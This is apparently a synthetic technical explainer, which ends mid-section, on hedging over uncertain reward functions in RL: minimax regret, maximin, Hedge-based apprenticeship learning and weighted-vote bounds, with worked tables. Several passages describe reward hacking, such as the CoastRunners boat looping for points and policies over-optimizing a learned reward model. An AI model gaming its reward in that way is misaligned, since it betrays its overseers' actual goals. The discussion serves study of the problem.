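# Hedging across reward hypotheses and policies when the true objective is uncertain

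## Acting on a learned reward that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In the usual formalism, a *reward function* assigns a number to every combination of a state, an action and the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *value* of a policy under a reward function is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

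A programmer can write down the reward function for a board game, such as one point for a win, but nobody knows how to write one for tidying a room or giving a helpful answer. Engineers therefore fit a reward function, called a *learned reward model*, to human choices, ratings or demonstrations, and train a policy to score well on it. The learned model may be wrong. One response is to hedge across several *reward hypotheses*, which are reward functions that agree with the evidence. The system acts so that it does not do very badly whichever one turns out to be the true objective.

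### Rewards that stand in for a goal

The problem of faulty rewards predates learned rewards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

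The learning algorithm worked as intended here, and the policy was excellent under the reward function it had. "Score points" and "win the race" are two reward hypotheses that roughly agree about ordinary racing but disagree strongly about the lagoon. A system that took both into account would have had a reason to avoid the lagoon, because the result there is terrible under one of them.

Learning the reward from people was meant to help with such cases. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that later work built on. The policy produces some behaviour. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns to predict a reward for every step, in such a way that the summed rewards explain the choices:

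P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(total for clip 1) / [exp(total for clip 1) + exp(total for clip 2)]

The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If clip 1 leads by one point, the formula gives about a 73 percent chance that the person will choose it. The policy trains on the predicted rewards while new comparisons keep coming in. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward seems hard to write by hand.

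Developers of language models adopted the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with people comparing two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that the learned score is a stand-in estimated from limited comparisons "and then optimized as if it were the objective". They add that training makes the error worse because it shifts the policy towards answers unlike those that people compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate. In a controlled study they cite by Gao and colleagues, the learned score kept rising during training while a stronger reference reward peaked and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising what it was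 meant to measure, among the method's central concerns.

### Why the evidence leaves several reward functions standing

Many reward functions can fit a few thousand comparisons, and several can still fit even when the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which ones remain for each common type of data.

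An expert's demonstrations can fit more than one reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which an expert always takes the same action. From one state, that action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any of these three states could explain the expert's behaviour equally well. The earlier *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterized the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal.

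Comparisons can also fail to identify the best policy. Under the formula above, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises the total for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so no predicted choice changes. The best policy can change, however. In a maze that ends at the exit, a large bonus for each step makes it best to wander forever, while a penalty for each step makes it best to leave quickly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this can happen in any task whose length varies, and that in some decision problems even error-free comparisons never provide enough information to recover the best policies.

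Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable when every reward function compatible with the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. For most data sources, the ambiguity is tolerable when the question is which policy is optimal in the environment that supplied the data. (Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only a ranking, and finding an optimal policy in an environment with chance outcomes requires more than a ranking.) This guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance. A reward of 0 at X and 10 at Y has the same average as 10 at X and 0 at Y, so an expert's behaviour can't show which is correct. If the action always leads to X in deployment, it is worth 0 under one hypothesis and 10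 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result: wherever the dynamics differ between training and deployment, a reward learned from such data can take any value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it doesn't cover simpler reward functions.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward, and call the set of reward functions that satisfy all the constraints the *feasible set*. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and plan as if it were the true reward, without estimating how much worse the results could be if it isn't. Much of the work on language models does the same. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that report their uncertainty, notes that most approaches still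 give a single number for each answer. Researchers who do represent the uncertainty mostly use an *ensemble*, which is several models trained for the same task.

### Regret, and three rules for choosing

To say how bad a wrong guess is, one needs a measure. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, build theirs in stages. The *regret* of a policy under one reward function is the value of the best policy for that function minus the value of the policy used. Its *worst-case regret* is the largest regret it has under any hypothesis in the set. *Minimax regret* is the rule that picks the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. In symbols, with V(π, R) for the value of policy π under reward function R:

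- regret(π, R) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, R) − V(π, R)
- worst-case regret(π) = max over all R in the set of regret(π, R)
- minimax regret: choose the π that makes worst-case regret(π) as small as possible

If the chosen policy has a worst-case regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever hypothesis in the set is true.

A small example makes the rules easy to compare. Three reward hypotheses, R1, R2 and R3, are still consistent with the evidence, and the system can take one of four actions. Action A suits R1, B suits R2, D is a compromise, and E is doing nothing.

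| Choice | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Value under R3 | Lowest value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Even random mix of A and B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D, compromise | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E, do nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

A system that commits to R1 takes A. If R2 is the true objective, the system gets 2 when 10 was available, a regret of 8. Choosing between A and B by coin toss reduces the expected regret to 4. The minimax regret choice is D, which falls short of the best action by 3 under R1, 3 under R2 and 1 under R3. Randomizing can't reduce the maximum expected regret below 3, because D's values under R1 and R2 add up to 14, more than any other action's, so every mixture yields an expected value of 7 or less under at least one of the two.

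*Maximin* uses values where minimax regret uses shortfalls, and picks the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest. Here that is E, which guarantees 3 but has a regret of 7 if either R1 or R2 is true. Under R3 nothing is worth more than 3, so R3 is the worst case for every action. Choosing E over D therefore gives up 4 points under each of R1 and R2 to gain 1 point under R3. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. For example, they agree when the best attainable value is the same under every hypothesis, because regret is then that constant minus the value.

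The worst-case rule and minimax regret both come from mid-century statistics. Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, he treated a decision as a two-person zero-sum game and proved under weak conditions that a solution exists. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he wanted to act reasonably without specifying a prior, that is, probabilities for the possible states of the world. Leonard Savage found Wald's criterion "ultrapessimistic" and proposed minimax regret in 1951, though Regan and Boutilier note that he did not endorse it. When Wang and colleagues trained language models with each rule, the models trained to limit worst-case regret reached a peak of 1.43 on a held-out reference reward. Those trained to protect worst-case value reached 0.79, below the 1.20 of a standard training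 method without either safeguard.

Under the remaining rule, the system assigns a credence to each hypothesis and picks the action with the highest *expected value*. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in R1, R2 and R3, the expected values are 5.6 for A, 4.0 for B, 6.0 for D and 3.0 for E, so the system picks D and in effect hedges. With credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A rises to 8.2 and D only to 6.5, so the system picks A, just as it would if it were committed to R1. Averaging therefore protects against a wrong reward only while credence is spread across the hypotheses. If the credences in R2 and R3 stay in a ratio of three to two, A already overtakes D once the credence in R1 passes about 0.56.

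This happens because value is linear in the reward, which makes a policy's average value over many reward functions equal to its value under the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean reward. A system that averages its hypotheses therefore still optimizes a single reward function, though a better-informed one. Whether that is a defect depends on how reliable the credences are. If R1 really is 80 percent likely, A is the sensible choice, with an expected regret of 1.1 against 2.8 for D. If the 80 percent comes from overconfidence in a badly fitted model, the chosen action reflects that overconfidence. Minimax regret avoids this mistake by ignoring the credences, but it therefore gives a far-fetched hypothesis as much weight as a likely one.

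Another awkward feature of minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the existing options it selects. Suppose a fifth action F becomes available, worth 0 under R1 and R2 and 12 under R3. The regret of D under R3 rises to 10, that of E rises to 9, and F itself has a worst-case regret of 10. If the system must choose one action outright, minimax regret now selects E instead of D, even though F is not chosen. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and some of them reject the rule because of it. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends the rule, agreeing with Amartya Sen that such axioms do not by themselves settle which criterion is good. It adds that no other option dominates a unique minimax-regret choice. That reply seems fair, but it still leaves an engineer with a system whose behaviour can depend on which options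 someone thought to list.

The choice also depends on the units of each reward hypothesis. If every value under R3 is multiplied by ten, D's worst-case regret becomes 10 while E's stays at 7, so the choice among the four actions moves to E. Even error-free comparisons cannot rule out such a rescaling, because it leaves every ranking unchanged. Someone has to choose a common scale for the hypotheses before any rule can trade one off against another.

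### Committees of hypotheses and committees of policies

A system can keep alternative reward hypotheses or alternative policies. A *committee of reward hypotheses* is a set of reward functions that the system combines by averaging, voting or a worst-case rule to score its possible actions. Christiano and colleagues used one in 2017. They trained several reward predictors on different random resamples of the comparisons, put them on a common scale and averaged the results. Other researchers penalize answers on which the members disagree. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means scoring a policy by a low but plausible estimate of its value.

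A system with a *committee of policies* keeps several complete ways of behaving and chooses among them, mixes them, or acts only where they agree. One example is *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), which measures regret as above over a finite list of possible models of the problem. These models may differ in their rewards and in how the environment behaves. How well a committee can do depends on when the system learns which model is true. According to *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026), Lutz and colleagues prepare a few policies and select one after identifying the model. The paper's own method instead recommends sets of acceptable actions while the model is still unknown.

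In the example, a system that prepares A, B and E and learns which hypothesis is true before acting has no regret. If it must act first, its best option is the coin toss between A and B, which has a worst-case regret of 4. Lowering that to 3 requires D, which is not in this committee of policies. D is second best under every hypothesis, so a developer who trains one policy per hypothesis and then picks among them will never produce it. A committee of reward hypotheses that scores all the available actions can find it.

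### One uncertain objective, or several people

So far R1, R2 and R3 have been rival guesses about a single objective, and at most one is right. The same table could also describe three groups of people who want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures these two cases separately. It treats the spread across an ensemble as a sign of too little data, and the spread among human annotators as a sign that the objective itself is ambiguous. But annotators also sometimes disagree because one of them was tired or the instructions were unclear. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing those cases while recording the disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experience.

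More data can reduce uncertainty about one objective, but it cannot make people agree. D's regrets of 3, 3 and 1 also mean different things in the two cases. Only one of them will occur if the rewards are rival guesses about one objective, but all three will occur, to different people, if the rewards belong to three groups. Whether a small group should bear a large loss is then a question of fairness, which can't be settled by assigning credences.

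Standard training does not separate differences among annotators from uncertainty about a single objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when annotators differ in ways the data do not record, ordinary preference learning combines their preferences according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many alternatives they beat across all the ballots. An annotator can therefore gain influence by misreporting. Wang and colleagues explicitly define the true reward as the average over all users, and hedge only over errors in estimating that average. Most of the hedging in the following sections likewise assumes one objective, however defined, and addresses uncertainty about what it is.

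The claim to test is that hedging limits the worst loss but does somewhat worse if the favoured hypothesis is right. In the example, a system that favours R1 but chooses D gives up 3 points if R1 is true, and gains 5 if R2 is true and 2 if R3 is. These differences follow directly from the table. Whether the claim holds for a real system depends on whether the hypotheses it keeps include one close to the true objective, and whether it has an option like D.

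## Proofs that hedging over reward hypotheses limits regret

Hedging can work only if the system keeps a hypothesis close to the true objective and has a policy that does tolerably under all the hypotheses it keeps. One short inequality puts a number on each condition. Let H be the set of reward hypotheses and R* the true reward function, which need not belong to H. Suppose some member R of H values every policy to within e of its true value. Replacing R by R* then raises the value of the best available policy by at most e, and lowers the value of the policy in use by at most e. Regret is the difference between these two values, so for any policy π:

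regret(π, R*) ≤ regret(π, R) + 2e ≤ worst-case regret(π) + 2e

The last step needs only that R is in H, so nobody has to know which member is the accurate one.

Optimizing one learned reward model M is the special case in which H contains only M. The resulting policy has no regret under M, so its true regret is at most twice M's distance from the truth. The regret can reach this bound. Suppose M assigns a value of 5 to each of two policies and the system picks the first. If their true values are 4 and 6, M is off by 1 on both and the regret is 2.

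Suppose all values lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and M is off by up to 0.3. Optimizing M then guarantees regret of at most 0.6. If a wider set contains a hypothesis that is off by at most 0.05, and the system has a policy with a worst-case regret of 0.2 over that set, hedging guarantees regret of at most 0.3. These are only upper bounds, so the policy that optimizes M may still do better than the hedged one. If M is off by only 0.1, its bound falls to 0.2, which is lower than the bound for hedging.

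An engineer rarely knows how far a fitted model is from the truth, but can choose e in advance by building a *covering set*, a finite set with at least one member within a stated distance of every reward function thought possible. Suppose ten unknown numbers between 0 and 1 determine the reward. To cover each number to within 0.1, the set needs five grid points per number, or 5^10 (about 9.8 million) hypotheses. To cover each to within 0.05, it needs ten points per number, or ten billion hypotheses. A larger set also makes the other term harder to control, because adding a hypothesis can raise a policy's worst-case regret but never lower it.

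### Mixing the optimal policies

A simple random policy gives a first upper bound on worst-case regret. Suppose there are n reward hypotheses, with values between 0 and 1, and the system has an optimal policy for each. At the start, it picks one of these n policies uniformly at random and follows it throughout. Whichever hypothesis is true, the system has a 1/n chance of picking the policy optimal for that hypothesis, and the other policies are worth at least 0. Its expected value is therefore at least 1/n of the best possible value, so its regret is at most 1 − 1/n.

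For some problems no policy does better. Suppose there are n actions, and each hypothesis gives a reward of 1 to its own action and 0 to the rest. Any policy gives at least one action a probability of 1/n or less, so its regret is at least 1 − 1/n if that action is the right one. The best guarantee any policy can give is therefore a regret of at most 0.5 for two hypotheses and 0.9 for ten. For the 9.8 million hypotheses in the grid it is about 0.9999999, almost the maximum possible regret of 1.

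Most problems are kinder than this, because some policies serve several hypotheses at once. The best mix always exists when the policies and hypotheses are finite in number. A mix is a list of probabilities, and its regret under each hypothesis is a weighted sum of the regrets of its parts. Worst-case regret is the largest of these sums, so it varies continuously with the probabilities, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set reaches its minimum somewhere. John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-person games gives the value of that minimum:

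smallest worst-case regret of any mix = largest value, over all weightings of the hypotheses, of the smallest average regret

On the right-hand side, an opponent first announces a weight for each hypothesis, and the system then chooses the policy with the lowest average regret. A single weighting is therefore enough to show that nothing can beat a given mix. The previous section used equal weights on R1 and R2 to show this for the compromise D.

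The theorem also shows that the minimax mix is optimal for a single reward function, the average of the hypotheses under the opponent's weighting. But optimizing this average directly can lose the mix's regret guarantee. In the problem with n actions, equal weights make all the actions equally good on average, so a system that optimized the average could choose any one of them and have a regret of 1. The even mix guarantees a regret of at most 1 − 1/n.

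### Matching a demonstrator under every weighting

The guarantee is poor for large n because regret compares the system with a different policy for each hypothesis, and the system can follow only one policy. A demonstrator's policy is the same benchmark under every hypothesis, and a learner can match it under all of them at once.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proves that hedging over reward hypotheses limits regret for a learner that watches an expert act but never sees a reward. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as a car's speed, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Each choice of weights is a reward hypothesis, so there are infinitely many. The designer must choose the sign of each feature so that more of it never lowers the true reward when everything else is equal.

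The learner's lead over the expert under any weighting is the weighted sum of its leads on each feature. That sum is smallest when all the weight is on the feature where its lead is smallest. To do at least as well as the expert under every weighting, the learner therefore needs only a lead of zero or more on each of the k features.

Syed and Schapire treat this as a game in which the learner picks a mix of policies and an opponent then picks the reward weights that minimize the learner's advantage over the expert. If the opponent had to move first, the learner could use an optimal policy for the resulting reward, which would do at least as well as the expert. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't change the value of the game, so some mix of policies does at least as well as the expert under every weighting.

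Finding that mix by brute force is infeasible, because even 100 states with two actions each allow 2^100 deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire instead use *Hedge*, also called the multiplicative weights algorithm, which Freund and Schapire developed for repeated decisions. Hedge keeps a weight on each of k options. After each round, it multiplies each weight by exp(−β × loss), where that option's loss lies between 0 and 1 and β sets the step size. Over T rounds, with a suitable β, Hedge's total loss exceeds that of the best single option by at most 2√(T ln k).

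In the apprenticeship game, Hedge plays the opponent and the options are the features. Each round has four steps:

1. Turn the current weights into a reward function.
2. Compute an optimal policy for that reward function.
3. Measure the policy's lead over the expert on each feature.
4. Reduce the weight of each feature, most sharply where the lead is largest.

If the first policy drives fast and carelessly, the weight on safety increases, and the next policy drives more cautiously. After T rounds, the learner returns a mixed policy, which means picking one of the T policies at random and following it from start to finish.

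The proof has two steps. First, the learner uses an optimal policy for the announced weights in every round, so its weighted lead is never negative. Second, Hedge chooses those weights to make the lead small, and over many rounds it does nearly as well as if it had put all its weight on the learner's worst feature from the start. The learner's average lead on that feature therefore can't be far below zero, and the mix of its policies achieves exactly this average lead.

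*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for average reward per step, with features between 0 and 1. The bound above then means that after T rounds with k features, the mix falls short of the expert by at most 4√(ln k / T), plus the error in estimating the expert's features. Reducing this first term to 0.1 takes about 7,400 rounds with 100 features and about 14,700 with 10,000. Squaring the number of features only doubles the number of rounds, because the bound depends on the logarithm of k. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which tries to reproduce the expert's features, needed a number of rounds proportional to k ln k.

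Syed and Schapire also allow for a true reward that is not exactly a weighted sum of the features. If the closest weighted sum is off by at most ε in every state, their bound grows by 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step into the future. An error of ε per step adds up to ε/(1 − γ) in value, which counts once for the learner and once for the expert, like the 2e in the covering inequality.

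The learner can also beat the expert. Syed and Schapire tested this in a small simulator of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied the speed and the collisions, while the game-playing learner kept the speed but had 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and kept leaving the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior too, but the game-playing learner drove at medium speed and never hit a car or left the road.

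These gains depend on knowing the sign of each feature, meaning whether it is good or bad. A designer who is unsure can include both the feature and its negative, but the opponent can then penalize departures from the expert in either direction. The value of the game drops to zero, and the learner imitates the expert, including the expert's faults. Hedging over both signs protects against a wrong guess but gives up the improvement a correct guess would bring. Without an expert, the same algorithm maximizes the lowest value over all weightings, which is the maximin rule.

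Step 2 takes a lot of computation because it solves a whole decision problem in every round. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) replaces it with a single small improvement to the policy, followed by a small change to the opponent's reward. The method works without a model of how the environment responds to the learner's actions. Over K episodes, the learner's total shortfall against the expert has one term proportional to √K and another proportional to K that shrinks only with more expert data.

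### Learning from correct answers alone

Language models also learn from demonstrations when they train on questions with expert answers. A question may have thousands of good answers, but the training data show only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a learner can do from such data if it knows only that the true reward belongs to a finite class. In the simplest version, a reward function marks each answer to each question as correct (1) or incorrect (0), every question has at least one correct answer, and the demonstrator never makes a mistake. The learner answers a question, then sees the demonstrator's answer, but isn't told whether its own answer was also correct.

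An example with two reward functions shows why committing to one is dangerous. Each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the strict reward only 0 is correct, and under the lenient reward both are. If the strict reward is true, every demonstration is a 0, and the lenient reward fits the demonstrations perfectly no matter how many there are. A learner that commits to the lenient reward may therefore answer 1 on every new question and be wrong every time. Suppose the learner instead picks the answer that is correct under the most rewards that fit the demonstrations. It will choose 0, which is correct under both rewards, while 1 is correct under only one. The learner is then right every time without finding out which reward is true.

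The standard way to train on demonstrations is maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail in the same way. If the candidates are all the policies that give only correct answers under some reward in the class, then on questions outside the training set, the chosen policy only has to be correct under one of the rewards that fit the data. Restricting the candidates to policies that choose evenly among the correct answers doesn't fix this. Suppose 100 answers are correct under one reward and 101 under another, with only one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that one. Maximum likelihood favours the reward with 100 correct answers, because it gives the observed answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. If the other reward is true, the trained policy is right 1 percent of the time,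 however much data it has. A vote would choose the shared answer, which is correct under both rewards.

Plain majority voting over a class of N reward functions makes at most N − 1 mistakes, which is a weak guarantee. After each demonstration, the learner discards every reward function under which the demonstrated answer is incorrect, and it answers the next question by majority vote among the rest. If some answer is correct under all the remaining rewards, the vote selects it, and the learner can't be wrong because the true reward is among them. Otherwise, the learner may err, but whatever the demonstrator shows is incorrect under at least one remaining reward, so the learner discards at least one.

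In ordinary classification, where each question has exactly one right answer, majority voting over N hypotheses makes at most log2 N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Here, a reward function that supports a wrong answer can remain in consideration, because the demonstrated answer may also be correct under it. Joshi and colleagues construct classes of N reward functions for which majority voting makes about N/2 mistakes.

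Their improved rule gives every reward function a starting weight of 1 and picks the answer with the most total weight behind it. Once the demonstration arrives, it updates each weight:

- It deletes the reward function if the demonstrated answer is incorrect under it.
- It keeps the weight unchanged if both the demonstrated answer and the learner's answer are correct under it.
- It doubles the weight if the demonstrated answer is correct under it but the learner's answer is not.

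The learner can apply the rule without knowing whether it made a mistake, because the rule only compares two known answers using the known reward functions in the class.

The proof that the learner makes at most log2 N mistakes bounds the total weight of the reward functions. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the demonstrated answer had no more. Reward functions under which both answers are correct keep their weight and count equally toward both. Without them, the demonstrated answer still has no more weight behind it than the learner's answer. Doubling adds the demonstrated answer's share of this remaining weight and deletion removes at least the learner's share, so the total never rises above its starting value of N. The true reward is never deleted, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the total,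 so 2^M ≤ N and M ≤ log2 N.

A class of eight reward functions from the lower-bound construction shows the difference. There are three questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1. Under the true reward, r1, the only correct answer to every question is 1. Under r2 and r3, only 0 is correct on question 1, and both answers are correct on the other questions. Rewards r4 and r5 follow the same pattern for question 2, and r6 and r7 for question 3. Under r8, both answers are always correct. The demonstrator always answers 1, and the learner breaks ties in favour of 0.

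| Question | Majority: count for 0 and for 1 | Majority's answer | Weighted rule: weight for 0 and for 1 | Weighted rule's answer | Weight of r1 afterwards | Total weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 6 | 0, wrong | 7 and 6 | 0, wrong | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 0, wrong | 5 and 5 | 0, wrong | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 and 2 | 0, wrong | 3 and 5 | 1, right | 4 | 5 |

Majority voting makes three mistakes. The weighted rule makes two, or one if both of the ties that then arise go to 1. The gap widens quickly as the construction grows. With 1,000 reward functions and 499 questions, majority voting is wrong on every question, while the weighted rule makes at most nine mistakes.

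This rule moves weight towards hypotheses under which the learner has done badly, so the weights are not credences. After question 1, r1 and r4 explain the demonstration equally well, but the weight of r1 doubles and that of r4 does not, because the learner's answer was wrong under r1. Hedge similarly moves weight towards the features on which an apprentice trails the expert. As a result of this weighting, the bound holds simultaneously for every reward function that fits all the demonstrations, including the true one.

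Each answer still optimizes a single reward function, the weighted average, which need not belong to the original class. For example, the average of the strict and lenient rewards gives 0.5 to the answer 1, while every reward function in that class gives only 0 or 1. The policy that optimizes an average can also differ from every member's optimal policy, as D does in the earlier table. Learning theorists call a learner that can choose such a policy *improper*. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a learner restricted to policies that are optimal for some member could also achieve a logarithmic bound. Their rule differs from averaging once and optimizing the result because it changes the weights after each demonstration.

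No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than log2 N mistakes in general for a class of N reward functions. Suppose there are m questions with two possible answers each, and the class contains all N = 2^m ways of choosing one correct answer per question. Whatever the learner answers, some member of the class makes it wrong all m times. If the learner may give k answers to each question and needs only one to be right, the bound falls to log N in base k + 1. For a class of about a million reward functions, allowing three answers lowers the bound from 20 mistakes to 10.

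To turn the rule into a policy for new questions, the learner runs through m training examples once, stores the policy it used at each step, and picks one of the stored policies at random for each new question. If the questions are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error rate is at most log2 N divided by m. For a reward model with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each, log2 N is at most 32,000, so 3.2 million examples would bring the expected error rate to at most 1 percent.

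Demonstrators also make mistakes, and rewards are often a matter of degree. For rewards between 0 and 1, Joshi and colleagues replace deletion and doubling with gentler changes. They multiply each weight by (1 + γ) raised to the learner's regret on that question under that reward function, and by (1 − γ) raised to the demonstrator's regret. Here γ is a step size, not the discount factor used earlier. For γ up to 1/2, the totals over all the questions satisfy:

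learner's regret ≤ (1 + 2γ) × demonstrator's regret + (log2 N)/γ

For a class of about a million reward functions, log2 N is about 20. If the demonstrator loses 1,000 points over 10,000 questions and the step size γ is 0.1, the learner loses at most 1,200 + 200 = 1,400 points. If the demonstrator loses only 100 points, setting γ to about 0.32 gives a bound of about 226 points. Choosing γ well therefore requires a rough idea of how good the demonstrator is.

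The learner's error also falls faster with more data when the demonstrator is perfect. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about ten times as many examples, but it can take a hundred times as many when the demonstrator is imperfect. Syed and Schapire's method, with each reward function treated as one feature, has the slower rate in both cases and makes many passes over the data.

All these bounds assume that the true reward is in the class. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that when the data are demonstrations, some classes are learnable only under this assumption. In ordinary classification, where each question has one right answer, dropping the assumption does not change which classes are learnable. The other obstacle is computation, because a direct implementation stores one weight per reward function, which could mean 2^32,000 weights for the model with 1,000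 parameters.

### Continuous reward classes

A reward that depends on continuous parameters belongs to an infinite class, so log2 N gives no bound. A covering set can replace the class, but any fixed set leaves a small error that can recur on every question. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removes this error by using covering sets at every level of accuracy together.

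Dewasurendra measures the distance between two reward functions by the largest difference between the regrets they assign to the same answer. This distance doesn't change if a constant is added to the rewards of all the answers to a question, and no demonstration could reveal such a constant. The distance is at most twice the largest difference between the rewards themselves, for the same reason that e appears twice in the covering inequality.

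With a single covering set of accuracy ε, the learner treats an answer as good under a member if the answer's regret under that member is at most ε. Every optimal demonstration is good under the member closest to the true reward, so the rule never deletes that member. If the learner's answer is also good under it, the answer's true regret is at most 2ε. Each answer with a larger regret doubles that member's weight, so the number of such answers is at most log2 of the set's size. The remaining answers each have regret of up to 2ε, which adds at most 2εT over T questions. A smaller ε reduces this term but requires a larger set, so the bound grows with the logarithm of T even with the best choice of ε.

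The new algorithm uses accuracies of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. It splits a total starting weight of 1 among the levels, with 2^−j going to level j. The members of all the covering sets vote together, because separate votes at each level could recommend different answers and the proof relies on a single answer having the most weight. As before, the total weight never rises, and each level has one member close to the truth. The number of answers with regret above 2^−j is therefore at most log2 of the size of that level's set, plus j. Large regrets are rare because coarse sets are small, and small regrets, though more numerous, add little to the total.

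If a set of accuracy ε needs at most (A/ε)^d members, where d is roughly the number of parameters, adding up the levels gives:

total regret ≤ d(log2 A + 3) + 2

The bound does not depend on the number of questions. With d = 10 and A = 3, it is about 48. A single covering set, with the best accuracy for the number of questions, has a bound of about 201 for a million questions and about 301 for a billion. Earlier general bounds for recommending items from arbitrary menus to a user with unknown linear preferences either grew with log T or were exponential in d.

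No learner can guarantee total regret below order d. Suppose there are d questions with two answers each, and an independent coin toss for each question decides which answer is worth 1 and which is worth 0. Before the first demonstration on a question, the learner has no information about that toss, so it is wrong half the time and its expected loss across the d questions is d/2. With imperfect demonstrators, Dewasurendra's bound becomes a constant multiple of the demonstrator's total regret plus a term of order d.

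The proof requires a class that contains the true reward and has a finite covering set at every accuracy. It does not make the method practical for large models, because the number of voting members can grow like T raised to a power proportional to d. With d = 10 and A = 3, the formula allows about 10^35 members at an accuracy of 1/1024. Dewasurendra also proves a bound for neural reward networks, but does not propose the vote as a way to train them. The exact algorithm is fast when a single parameter describes the whole class, and its running time then grows with the square of the number of questions.

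Both of Dewasurendra's experiments use such a class. In the first, which ran for 512 rounds, an adversary picked questions to exploit each learner's current errors. The combined vote had an average total regret of 2.07, against 88.92 for a single covering set of accuracy 1/4 and 21.32 for one of accuracy 1/32. The best single accuracy, chosen afterwards for each target, reached 2.00. At this length, the combined vote's only advantage over a well-chosen single set was that nobody had to choose the accuracy.

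The second experiment uses MovieLens 100K, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. Dewasurendra fitted a model that describes each user's taste with two numbers, took the ten users with the most ratings, and hid the direction of each user's taste from the learner. In each of 256 rounds, the learner recommended one of ten films and then saw which of them the user had rated highest. That film was not always the best one under the fitted model, so the demonstrations were imperfect. Average total regret was 3.53 for the vote, 14.82 for the demonstrated choices, and 7.74 for a standard learner that keeps a single estimate of the user's taste. The vote beat the demonstrations for all ten users and the standard learner for seven. All ten runs took under two seconds of computing time in total. The fitted model also served as the true reward, so the class contained the truth by construction.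 The regrets therefore measure agreement with that model, not how much the users would have enjoyed the films.

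## Guarantees for committees of policies

A single hedged policy can do no better than the best available compromise. In the three-hypothesis example, that compromise was D, with a worst-case regret of 3. Some problems have no compromise worth using. A system with a committee of policies does not have to fix its behavior in advance. It can choose a policy after getting more information about the objective, offer a user answers from several policies, or produce only outputs that enough of the policies agree on.

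When someone picks one member to use, the regret has two parts:

regret = (value of best policy − value of best member) + (value of best member − value of member used)

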